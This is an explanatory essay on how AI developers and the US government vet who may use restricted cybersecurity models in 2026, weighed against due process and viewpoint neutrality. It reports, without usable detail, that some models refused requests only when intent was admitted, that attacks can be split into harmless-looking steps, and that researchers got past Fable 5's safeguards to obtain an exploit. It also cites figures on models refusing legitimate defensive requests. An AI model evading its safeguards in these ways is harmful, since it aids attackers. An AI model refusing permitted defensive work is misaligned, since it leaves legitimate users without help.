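# Due process and viewpoint neutrality in deciding who may use restricted AI models

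## Why some AI models are restricted and what fair vetting means

A restricted AI model is one that only approved people or organisations may use. It may be a separate model that its developer keeps off general sale, or a version of a public model that refuses fewer requests. Vetting is the set of checks and judgments that a company, a government or both use to decide whom to approve. Restricted models became important in 2026, when AI grew so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that developers stopped offering their strongest systems to everyone. People disagree about what would make vetting fair.

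### One skill, two uses

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the programmers never meant to allow, and an exploit is the code or trick that takes advantage of it. Defenders have to find a vulnerability before they can repair it, and attackers do the same work to find one they can use to get in.

AI now does much of the work of finding and exploiting software flaws without help. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million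 times without detecting the problem. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine. Anthropic reported these flaws and the maintainers fixed them, but an attacker with the same model could have found the same flaws and would have had no reason to report them.

Such a capability is called dual-use. It is hard to tell from a request alone where the honest use ends, as an example in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) shows. If a user asks a model to check a private codebase for syntax errors, the request raises no concern. If the user asks for common security vulnerabilities instead, the request could be part of a routine audit or the first step of a break-in. A request for a working exploit for any vulnerability found sounds worse,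 but a penetration tester (someone whom an organisation pays to break into its own systems) may need one to prove that a flaw is real. An innocent explanation becomes unlikely only when the user tells the model to search the internet for targets and attack them.

For years developers relied mainly on training models to refuse dangerous-looking requests. Such models refuse some legitimate requests and comply with some dangerous ones. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 2,390 requests that students had typed while defending live systems in a sanctioned American competition, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of them overall, and 43.8% of those about hardening a system against attack. They refused 11.6% of requests that didn't mention authorisation and 21.8% of those that did. When the researchers removed the claim of authorisation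 from the same tasks, the latter rate fell to 13.7%. The researchers suspect that models have learned to treat such claims as a trick because attackers so often use them that way. The models all date from 2024, so these figures don't show how often current systems refuse. But the underlying difficulty remains, because a model that sees only text cannot check whether the writer is attacking or defending a system.

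Attackers, meanwhile, can get through. Linder and colleagues found that three leading models refused a request when its preamble admitted harmful intent but carried out the identical actions when the preamble was different, so an attacker can avoid refusal by leaving out the admission. A patient attacker can also split an attack into small requests that each look harmless.

### Selecting users

When a developer doesn't know who is asking or why, one option is to find out. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposed that a system refuse ambiguous requests by default but allow them for users who provide proof that is hard to fake, such as an identity document, a post at a known institution, or a professional certificate. A question about the surface proteins of viruses might require a biosafety certificate. Wybitul argues that users can only gain when the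 model would have refused their request anyway, since they can either accept the refusal or go through the check. Wybitul also concedes that such a system makes surveillance possible by tying real names to what people ask, and that it can shut out honest researchers in countries that issue no suitable certificate.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still described schemes for authorising users as hypothetical. A year later, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposed that developers write a policy on permitted uses and then vet each user's identity and trustworthiness. A passport more or less settles identity, but vetting trustworthiness invites a judgment about character, associates and perhaps opinions, which causes most of the problems in this subject.

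By April 2026 the idea was in commercial use. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) is based on the premise that risk depends on the user as well as the model. OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber with it, a version with fewer restrictions for verified defenders. Some of them had complained that earlier models refused legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). For Anthropic, selecting users was a stopgap. The company wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone.

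Anthropic can still block some uses of its public models. Under its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), ordinary customers can use a public model to look for vulnerabilities in their own code, but automatic filters may interrupt them if they try to analyse malware or confirm that an exploit works. The filters are looser for customers approved through the program.

### How restriction grew in 2026

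OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, which *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites as a precedent for holding models back. In April 2026 Anthropic selected eleven named launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations to use Mythos Preview. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic added about 150 more in June and declined to name them. A week later it gave selected partners Mythos 5 and general customers Fable 5, which had extra protections, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026).

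On 12 June a US export-control directive barred foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switched them off for everybody. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group, and OpenAI, at the administration's request, opened its new GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) described these as customers the administration had approved. In its launch statement, which the Center for American Progress quotes, OpenAI described them more vaguely as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

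Fable 5 was open to the public from 1 July, while Anthropic worked with the government to widen access to Mythos, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). By mid-July, Constantin (2026) was reporting in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration dictated which companies could use new models from both developers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the administration's list of trusted partners, the organisations that get a new model before the public does, was still secret in August. Since October, Anthropic and the government have jointly reviewed new applicants for Anthropic's highest tier.

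### Two standards of fairness

Due process means reaching a decision fairly. It usually requires notice, reasons, a chance to answer, and a decision-maker with no stake in the result. Suppose a city wants to close a restaurant because an inspector reported finding rats. Under due process, the owner can see the report and tell someone other than the inspector if its photographs show the kitchen next door.

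Viewpoint neutrality means that government may not treat people differently because of the opinions they hold or express. A public library that lends out its meeting room can limit bookings to two hours and turn away groups that left a mess last time, but it cannot accept a booking from the landlords' association and refuse one from the tenants' union because the librarian sides with landlords.

In American constitutional law, due process and viewpoint neutrality bind the government. Whether they ever apply to a private company is a separate question, but anyone can use them as standards of fairness to judge any vetting system. A system can meet either standard and fail the other, as two hypothetical applicants show.

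The first is a self-employed penetration tester who applies for a restricted model. The vetter runs her name through a commercial database that has merged her record with that of a man convicted of computer fraud, and tells her in one line that she is not eligible. Refusing people with such convictions is a sensible policy, and the vetter would apply it to anyone of any party. She could correct the error in minutes with a birth certificate, but she does not know what went wrong. The vetter doesn't learn of the error either, and goes on trusting the database.

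The second applicant is an advocacy group that campaigns on a divisive issue (on either side) and writes the messaging software its members use. It wants to check that software for flaws. The vetter gives the group written notice, shows it the evidence, and lets it bring a lawyer and argue its case before a panel that has never heard of it. The panel finds that the group is who it claims to be, that its engineers are competent and that its security is sound. It still refuses access, because it considers the group's campaign harmful to the country. The panel got the facts right, so a second hearing would not help. The group needs a rule that bars the vetter from considering its politics.

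A fair vetter could still reject that group for other reasons, such as poor security. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether an otherwise identical group with the opposite politics would also have been refused. Answering that requires information about the decision, which is why the two standards depend on each other. If the panel had sent the group the same one-line letter that the tester got, the group could only have guessed at the reason, so poor procedure can hide a political reason as easily as a clerical mistake.

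### Discretion or rules

Vetters have decent reasons to want room for judgment. One is that applicants can game published criteria. If a vetter publicly asks for a company website and two client references, a criminal group can build a website and invent two clients. Some criteria are less vulnerable to this. A bank that tells customers to bring a passport, for example, does not make passports easier to forge. OpenAI evidently thinks some criteria still work when published, since it promises "clear, objective criteria" and names identity verification as one.

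Another reason is that a single mistaken approval can do great harm. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on the code of most of its June partners could affect more than 100 million people. A few cyberattacks cause most of the damage, as Linder and colleagues note, so a vetter who is nearly always right may still miss the case that matters most. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers real abuse from December 2025 to August 2026 and concludes that AI lets attackers move faster and across more ground with fewer resources. Those cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so applying the conclusion to Mythos is an inference, though a plausible one. Mistaken refusals also do harm, but it is harder to measure because nobody reports the flaws that rejected testers would have found.

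Time also limits how elaborate vetting can be. In a June post, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards. The independent developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, had backed the April restriction because it gave the software industry time to prepare, and a vetting process with months of hearings would use up that time. But Anthropic also wrote in the June post that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools. A small team can choose 50 partners by judgment, but it cannot choose 200,000 that way and still treat like cases alike, and written rules are faster at that scale.

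The case for rules has drawn support from people with different politics. Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the June approvals had "No law. No process. No oversight." Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration, called them an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", as PYMNTS reported. Partisanship is less likely to explain the objections of Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, who told Nolan that the administration was building a licensing regime behind closed doors, or of OpenAI, which took part in the process but said that government approval of customers should not become the long-term default. Thierer was criticizing the whole federal framework for reviewing models, which includes the partner list. That framework was still unpublished in October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

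With rules, applicants would know what to prepare, and those refused could see whether others got the same treatment. Rules would also protect honest vetters. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described trusted-partner status as possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. When a status is that valuable and no outsider knows how to get it, people will suspect favouritism even if every decision was sound. RUSI accepts that tiers of access can be reasonably defended, and asks who sets them, on what published criteria, and what recourse those left out have.

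The arguments for due process and for discretion conflict less than they seem to. A vetter can publish its criteria while keeping its methods for detecting forgeries secret. It can also decide quickly and hear objections afterwards. The case for discretion doesn't support considering an applicant's politics unless evidence shows that politics predicts misuse.

Individual reasons are harder to give because the vetter doesn't know whether it is writing to an honest applicant. Telling a criminal front company that its payment records exposed it would help the next one avoid detection by paying differently, but telling the penetration tester about the fraud conviction would let her clear her name the same afternoon.

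## How OpenAI and Anthropic decide who gets access

The penetration tester with the mistaken fraud conviction could apply to two large programmes, OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Both companies changed their rules during 2026, partly by editing help pages. A place in either programme is valuable to a security firm. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), these firms competed for decades on talent, data and infrastructure, and now compete on access to models too.

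### Applying to Daybreak

OpenAI's trusted-access programme, currently called Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red. Customers without approval can use OpenAI's general models to review and patch code. Blue makes several of those models refuse less often when a user wants to analyse malware, sort through vulnerability reports or respond to a break-in. Red is for penetration testing and writing exploits, and it adds a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber. The newer GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval on top of Red. OpenAI loosens the ordinary safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, a general model, only for Red users.

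The tester works for herself, so she can apply only for Blue. A few individuals hold Red as an exception, but OpenAI has no application form for it. She must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. She must also turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that disables passwords and emailed sign-in codes, and register a physical security key that meets the FIDO2 standard. A passkey saved on her phone does not count, and neither do two security key models that OpenAI has excluded. She can start the identity check only after meeting these requirements. If she loses every sign-in method and her recovery keys, she may lose the account permanently.

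These requirements are strict but clear, and she can find out in advance whether she meets them. Location is less clear, since OpenAI excludes some regions without naming them on its help pages. The hardware key stops a criminal from taking over her approved account with a stolen password, but it doesn't show what she intends to do.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out a separate route for organisations. The organisation fills in an intake form. Persona, a company that checks identities, emails the contact named on the form and verifies the business. OpenAI then carries out "internal eligibility and suitability checks" and decides whether the organisation qualifies for Blue, Red or both. Organisations with Red access must use single sign-on, which lets an employer control all its staff accounts in one place. By default, OpenAI accepts programmatic requests to GPT-6 Cyber only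 from network addresses on an approved list.

OpenAI's intake form, *Request Daybreak Access*, begins with a question about whether the applicant is a government body or is working for one. OpenAI doesn't explain on the form how the answer affects its decision. It warns that inaccurate or incomplete answers can delay an application or cause it to fail, and that it may ask for more information before and after it grants access.

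Passing the identity check, setting up the hardware key or signing a commercial contract does not guarantee approval. OpenAI says it also weighs factors such as "identity and trust verification", "risk considerations", the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Identity is a matter of fact, and an applicant can describe and partly document the intended use. But OpenAI does not define "risk considerations", which could include almost anything about an applicant.

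The ecosystem factor is unusual because it measures how much good an applicant would do. Someone who maintains a free encryption library used by millions of people would presumably do well on it. A tester who checks the booking systems of three small hotels may be just as honest and competent, but she strengthens much less of the ecosystem. If OpenAI can review only so many applicants, it makes sense to start with the library's maintainer. But a tester who is refused without explanation cannot tell whether OpenAI thought she was dangerous or merely unimportant. In April, OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria", a description that fits the hardware key much better than this factor.

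### How Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners

Anthropic first offered its strongest model to organisations it selected for Project Glasswing. It said that a successful attack on the code of any partner it added in June could be catastrophic. Most of these new partners provided critical infrastructure, in more than 15 countries, and they included industries that the first group had largely missed, such as power, water and healthcare. For later rounds, Anthropic planned to prioritise essential infrastructure, safety testers and maintainers of important open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

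This test identifies who most needs protection but not who can be trusted with a dangerous tool, since a company that runs essential software can still employ someone dishonest. Anthropic dealt with that risk separately, by making each partner meet security requirements before it got access. By August, Anthropic was expanding Glasswing with the US government and focusing on protectors of critical infrastructure that met strict security controls, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

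The August post also described a way to help defenders without vetting each of them for direct access. Anthropic reasoned that the model is most dangerous when a user can steer it freely, and much less dangerous when the user receives only a finished product such as a patch. It therefore let customers on its Enterprise plan run Mythos 5 inside a scanning tool that returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. A company that wants to repair its own code can benefit from the model this way even if Anthropic would never approve it for direct access. The tool is not a substitute for direct access for a penetration tester, who needs to prove that an attack works.

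Being left out of Glasswing was also a disadvantage. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). That number comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic considers it an undercount.

### Applying to the Cyber Verification Program

While Glasswing partners used Mythos, Anthropic ran the original Cyber Verification Program for users of its less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October it merged the two programs. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. All three include the same models but differ in how much the automatic filters block.

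Anthropic's access tiers differ greatly in how much their filters block. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports how the tiers performed when Anthropic tested them on CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated multi-stage attacks. The filters stopped the public model at the first prompt every time. With Defense Access, they stopped 46 of 50 attempts. With Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34 of the 50, as many as it did with no safeguards. Moving an applicant from Defense to Red Team Access therefore removes nearly all the protection these filters give against this kind of misuse, so it is reasonable for Anthropic to ask for more evidence before doing so.

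Defense Access is open to individuals and organisations for work such as incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a reported flaw is real. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants describe their security work, accept the terms and confirm that they have some basic account security. Claims Journal's October article described the eligible researchers as people with a record of reporting vulnerabilities. By December, Anthropic's list of what applicants had to prepare did not include proof of such a record.

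Only organisations can get Red Team Access, which permits authorised penetration testing and exploit development for up to 75 users. Anthropic publishes the evidence that it wants from each type of applicant:

- A company's own testing team must document the company's security programme, for example with a recognised audit certificate or a paid bug bounty (a standing offer of money to outsiders who report flaws) that has run for at least a year. It must name the team and its lead, confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and give evidence of skill, such as certifications or a redacted test report.
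- A testing firm needs one strong credential in its own name. Membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident responders, is enough. So is a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.
- A smaller firm with no such credential must have been in business for at least a year, publish information about its services and employ at least two testers with offensive security certifications. It also needs a redacted contract or test report, or a client's reference, from the past 12 months.
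- A government testing team gives much the same evidence as a company's team, but without the documents on a security programme.

Anthropic warns that matching one of these descriptions does not guarantee approval, but the lists are the most concrete part of either company's criteria. If the self-employed tester has registered a company and that company has a recent CVE credit, she has the evidence for Red Team Access. If the company has no recent credit, it needs two certified testers, and she is only one. She could reasonably call this rule arbitrary, but she knows what it is and could hire a second tester.

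Organisations in this tier must also attest that they carry out background checks, which leaves part of the judgment about individuals to their employers.

Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and allows up to 25 users. It is for organisations that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks that move money between banks. The applicant must show that it has authority to test such systems and explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid isn't enough by itself. New applicants also go through the joint review with the US government. Existing Glasswing partners moved into the tier without a new approval for current models, so those that joined in the spring hold the highest level of access based on a selection Anthropic made before it published any of these criteria.

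Most testing firms earn their living by testing clients' systems, but Red Team Access alone doesn't let them use the model for this. A firm needs a separate approval for each service, and its own staff must operate the model and review whatever the client receives. OpenAI's rules are less clear. OpenAI permits tests on systems the user doesn't own if the user has explicit authorisation, but it excludes security services offered to outsiders and refers firms with outside customers to a partner programme.

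OpenAI gives no deadline for a decision. Anthropic gives targets, which have changed over time. In July it aimed to answer within two business days, and in early October, after the merger, within seven. By December the target was two days for Defense and two weeks for Red Team, where heavy demand was slowing reviews. Specialized Access had no target. Anthropic faces no consequence for missing a target, and tells applicants they needn't reapply or contact support. But applicants waiting for a higher tier get a lower one in the meantime if they qualify for it.

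### Anthropic's published grounds for refusal

In October Anthropic listed five considerations that could lead it to refuse an organisation.

One was the nature of the work. Anthropic built the programme for defence, so a company whose main business lies elsewhere might not be eligible. The advocacy group that writes its own messaging software wants to defend that software, but its main business is campaigning. A reviewer could accept or reject the group without breaking the rule, depending on which fact they focused on.

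Another criterion was whether Anthropic could verify who the organisation was and what it did. An honest organisation may fail this check because it is new or has few public records, but it can at least get better documents.

An organisation can do much less about its legal environment. Anthropic considered local law and regulation, and the risk that someone might divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to hand over access. Suppose a hospital software company operates in a country where the security services can demand any firm's passwords. The company may have an excellent record and still be a risky customer, because it couldn't lawfully refuse such a demand. Anyone can look up the statute, but two careful reviewers might disagree about how likely the government is to use it against this company.

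Anthropic was also more cautious about organisations that mainly served military, intelligence or police customers, because it saw a higher risk that they would pass the capabilities on or use them for something else. It accepts applications from government testing teams, so government users are not banned. Who a firm's customers are is a matter of fact, but Anthropic did not say how many police contracts would be too many or what a firm could do to offset them.

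The last consideration was the tier itself, because requirements rise with the level of access.

Anthropic presented its five factors as examples, so it could refuse an applicant for some other reason. Neither company's stated factors mention political opinions or rule out considering them, and a reviewer who wanted to consider them could do so under the vaguer factors.

By 2 December the list was no longer on the programme's help page, which by then contained the detailed lists of evidence. Applicants could therefore learn more from the page about what to send, but less about why Anthropic might refuse them. The change helps a testing firm that is collecting certificates, but it is worse for the hospital software company, which could no longer learn there that its country's laws might count against it.

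These criteria cover only cybersecurity. Anthropic's biology safeguards apply in every tier, so approval does not help a vaccine researcher whom they block. The certificate system that Wybitul proposed for questions about viruses would have to be separate.

### After a refusal

In August 2026, OpenAI stated that its verification process "does not support retries or appeals" and that support staff could neither override a result nor give more details about the reason for it. By November, OpenAI let applicants try again if the verification system offered another attempt, but staff still could not override the result or explain the checks behind it.

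Two threads on OpenAI's forum illustrate what this is like for applicants, though forum complaints can't establish how often it happens.

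## How the US government came to influence the lists

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own partners. By the end of July, the Commerce Secretary had attached a list of approved organisations to a letter, officials had reviewed about 20 customer names for another model, and, if CNBC's sources are right, the White House had taken over the decision entirely. Officials did most of this in letters, calls and private meetings. Outsiders can check only an executive order, a few company statements and the passages that reporters quoted from two letters. Much of the rest comes from anonymous sources.

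### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Section 3 covers restricted models.

That section gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of what AI models can do in a cyberattack, with a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency would designate a model a "covered frontier model". In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers of covered models. Under it, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and could "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" who would get the model early.

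In the text, the 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to its "other trusted partners", which is earlier than the public release that news reports often give as the end point. The government can therefore examine a model before the first outside customer uses it, and can discuss who that customer should be.

The order does not define "trusted partner". Its stated purposes for early access are secure innovation and stronger critical infrastructure. In another section, Trump told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. These provisions give some idea of who might be among the first to get access, but not of what would disqualify an organisation or whose decision prevails if the developer and the government disagree about one. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce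 against the government in court, so a company that officials keep off a list would have to sue under some other law.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing or distributing AI models. Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that must approve a drug before anyone can sell it. Tech Policy Press notes that both a May draft and the final order forbid that approach. Infighting in the administration over how mandatory to make the programme delayed the order for weeks, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

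The denial covers only section 3, and a later clause preserves whatever powers agencies already have by law. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to impose a licence requirement on two AI models.

### The June letters to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the US government directed it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) the same day. It switched both models off for Americans too because, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

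Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Reuters saw a copy, and its report, published in Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), describes some of the contents. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He relied on a power under a 2018 export control statute that one expert said the department had never used, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance. Other experts doubted that export rules cover a model that customers use remotely. The two accounts are compatible, since Lutnick could name a general fear without giving the evidence for it. Anthropic said it had received that evidence only verbally.

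The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. These results come from a company defending its own product, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter backing its position within two days of the shutdown. According to the administration's account in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon raised concerns and Anthropic did not respond seriously.

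A second cause may have been more directly about who gets access. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), American officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China; the concern was reportedly about a South Korean telecommunications company. If so, the government was already objecting to a name on a private list while the public argument was about a jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards). Relations were also bad because, earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist.

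A person close to Anthropic also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its launch and approved its deployment. No document confirms this. If it is true, officials reversed themselves in three days. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), Rep. Liccardo's office told Lutnick that the action concerned one model but looked like a significant new use of export powers on AI.

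In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that safeguards now allowed "certain trusted partners", listed in an attachment called Annex A, to use Mythos 5. Semafor reported that the list had more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve these institutions, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. Controls stayed in place for every organisation outside the annex. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and did not mention Fable 5.

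This letter is the strongest evidence that the government controlled a list, because in it a cabinet secretary approved particular organisations and kept the power to remove them. But neither Axios nor Semafor reports who drew up the annex. Officials could have written it from scratch, or they could have taken Anthropic's own partner list and removed the names they disliked. A company left off the annex would have wanted to know which, to decide whether to complain to Anthropic or to the Commerce Department.

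On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Lutnick posted that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Only some earlier users of Mythos 5 regained access. Anthropic said it had restored the model for a set of American organisations and was still coordinating with the government about its other partners at home and abroad.

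The order requiring a licence had given the government influence over the list, and by Anthropic's account the company was still consulting the government about which partners to readmit after the requirement ended. It may simply have been keeping a promise, since Lutnick's second letter mentions a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Anthropic also promised federal testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, help from its own staff with the testing, and a significant allocation of computing power.

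### GPT-5.6 and its first 20 customers

OpenAI came under pressure before Anthropic had its models back. On 25 June Axios reported, from an unnamed source, that the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy and Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

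OpenAI confirmed the request the next day in its launch statement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, where it said only that it had shared its partners' participation with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" in a post that the Center for American Progress quotes, and said the company had been planning an open launch.

OpenAI told Fortune that it shared names with the government and received feedback, which is much weaker than asking permission, but it used stronger language elsewhere (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). The same article reports, on the company's word, that the government first had to clear customers. Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government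 to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

There were about 20 customers at launch, according to Axios. Bloomberg reported 20 partners, based on details OpenAI shared with employees. OpenAI's public announcement contains no number or names.

It is less clear who approved the customers. The two White House offices made the request, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model. Lutnick spoke to Altman two days before the launch and, according to an unnamed source, wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. None of the reports identifies the official or office that reviewed the customers, and none mentions a customer the government turned down. The reports support the conclusion that officials had a chance to object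 to each customer, but they don't show whether any official did so, or on what grounds.

GPT-5.6 became public on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, from another unnamed source, that the administration had given a "green light" after more testing and meetings. A White House official rejected that phrase, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and citing the June order, which disclaims any licensing requirement. By the official's account, companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

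That statement is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI said in June. OpenAI had planned to launch openly, and would have done so if the scope of the release had been entirely its decision. The official may have meant that OpenAI could lawfully have refused, which no public document contradicts. But even if it could, the company had to guess what would happen if it did.

### Gold Eagle

In the June order Trump also asked for a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. When many organisations scan the same programs with AI, they report the same flaws repeatedly and overwhelm the people who have to repair them. A clearinghouse can sort the reports, check which flaws are real and decide what to patch first. The White House launched one, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes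 it as a coordinating body that mostly does not order companies to fix anything. The administration had not said which agency would run it from day to day.

CNBC gave a very different account three days later. Two people familiar with the matter told the network that the administration was now dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that both developers' partner lists would need explicit government approval. The claim that Gold Eagle would do the approving seems to come from one of those two people. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) and Quartz (2026) summarise CNBC's report.

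A White House official told CNBC that participation was voluntary, that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases", and again that companies decide the timing and scope of releases. Scope includes who gets the model, so this directly contradicts CNBC's sources. Like those sources, the official was anonymous, but spoke for the White House.

The public text of the order partly supports both sides. It provides for the government to help select trusted partners, which makes CNBC's general claim believable. But that provision is in the section on the voluntary framework, while the clearinghouse is in a different section and has no role in choosing partners. The White House could have given Gold Eagle that role later without announcing it. CNBC's source could also have confused the two new programmes, an easy mistake in a week when one had just started and the other was still in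 draft.

The claim that the government approves every Anthropic partner still depends on CNBC's sources. Anthropic has acknowledged a smaller role for the government. Its rules since October mention a joint review with the government only for new applicants to its highest tier, which is its least restricted service.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that they met the deadline, but that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

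On 4 August, officials went through the AI model evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and others in Washington. The companies agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026). The administration said it had no plans to publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The administration gave no reason that would show whether it was protecting national security or avoiding outside comment.

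Secrecy also affects competition, because a developer that has read the framework can find out early whether its next model is likely to count as covered and plan the launch accordingly. In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right called for the framework's publication. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. But Forlini's sources mention smaller companies at the August meeting, so large companies were not the only ones to see the text.

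In September, The Information described confusion about membership of the programme. The order makes such confusion likely, because it has developers and the government choose trusted partners together but gives companies no way to apply. Suppose a regional bank wants early access to a new model to check its payment software. If it asks the developer, it may hear that the government has to agree. If it asks the White House, officials can repeat that such decisions are entirely up to the developers. Even if both answers were sincere, the bank would still not know what to send or to whom.

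The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project tried to get the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives anyone a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It filed a request on 7 August and then sued. In September it narrowed the request to four kinds of record:

- the text of the framework
- the terms on which AI companies take part in Gold Eagle
- the documents that identify the trusted partners
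- the legal authority for both programmes

The government answered on 30 October that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and it withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that the government had to supply, which lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

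The government claimed three exemptions for the framework, covering classified information, information that another statute protects, and privileged internal material such as deliberations between agencies. If the withheld document is the one that officials showed to Meta and Nvidia, a court may doubt that it still counts as internal. The other two exemptions would be harder to overcome. The index shows that a seven-page written framework exists, but not whether it contains clear criteria for partners.

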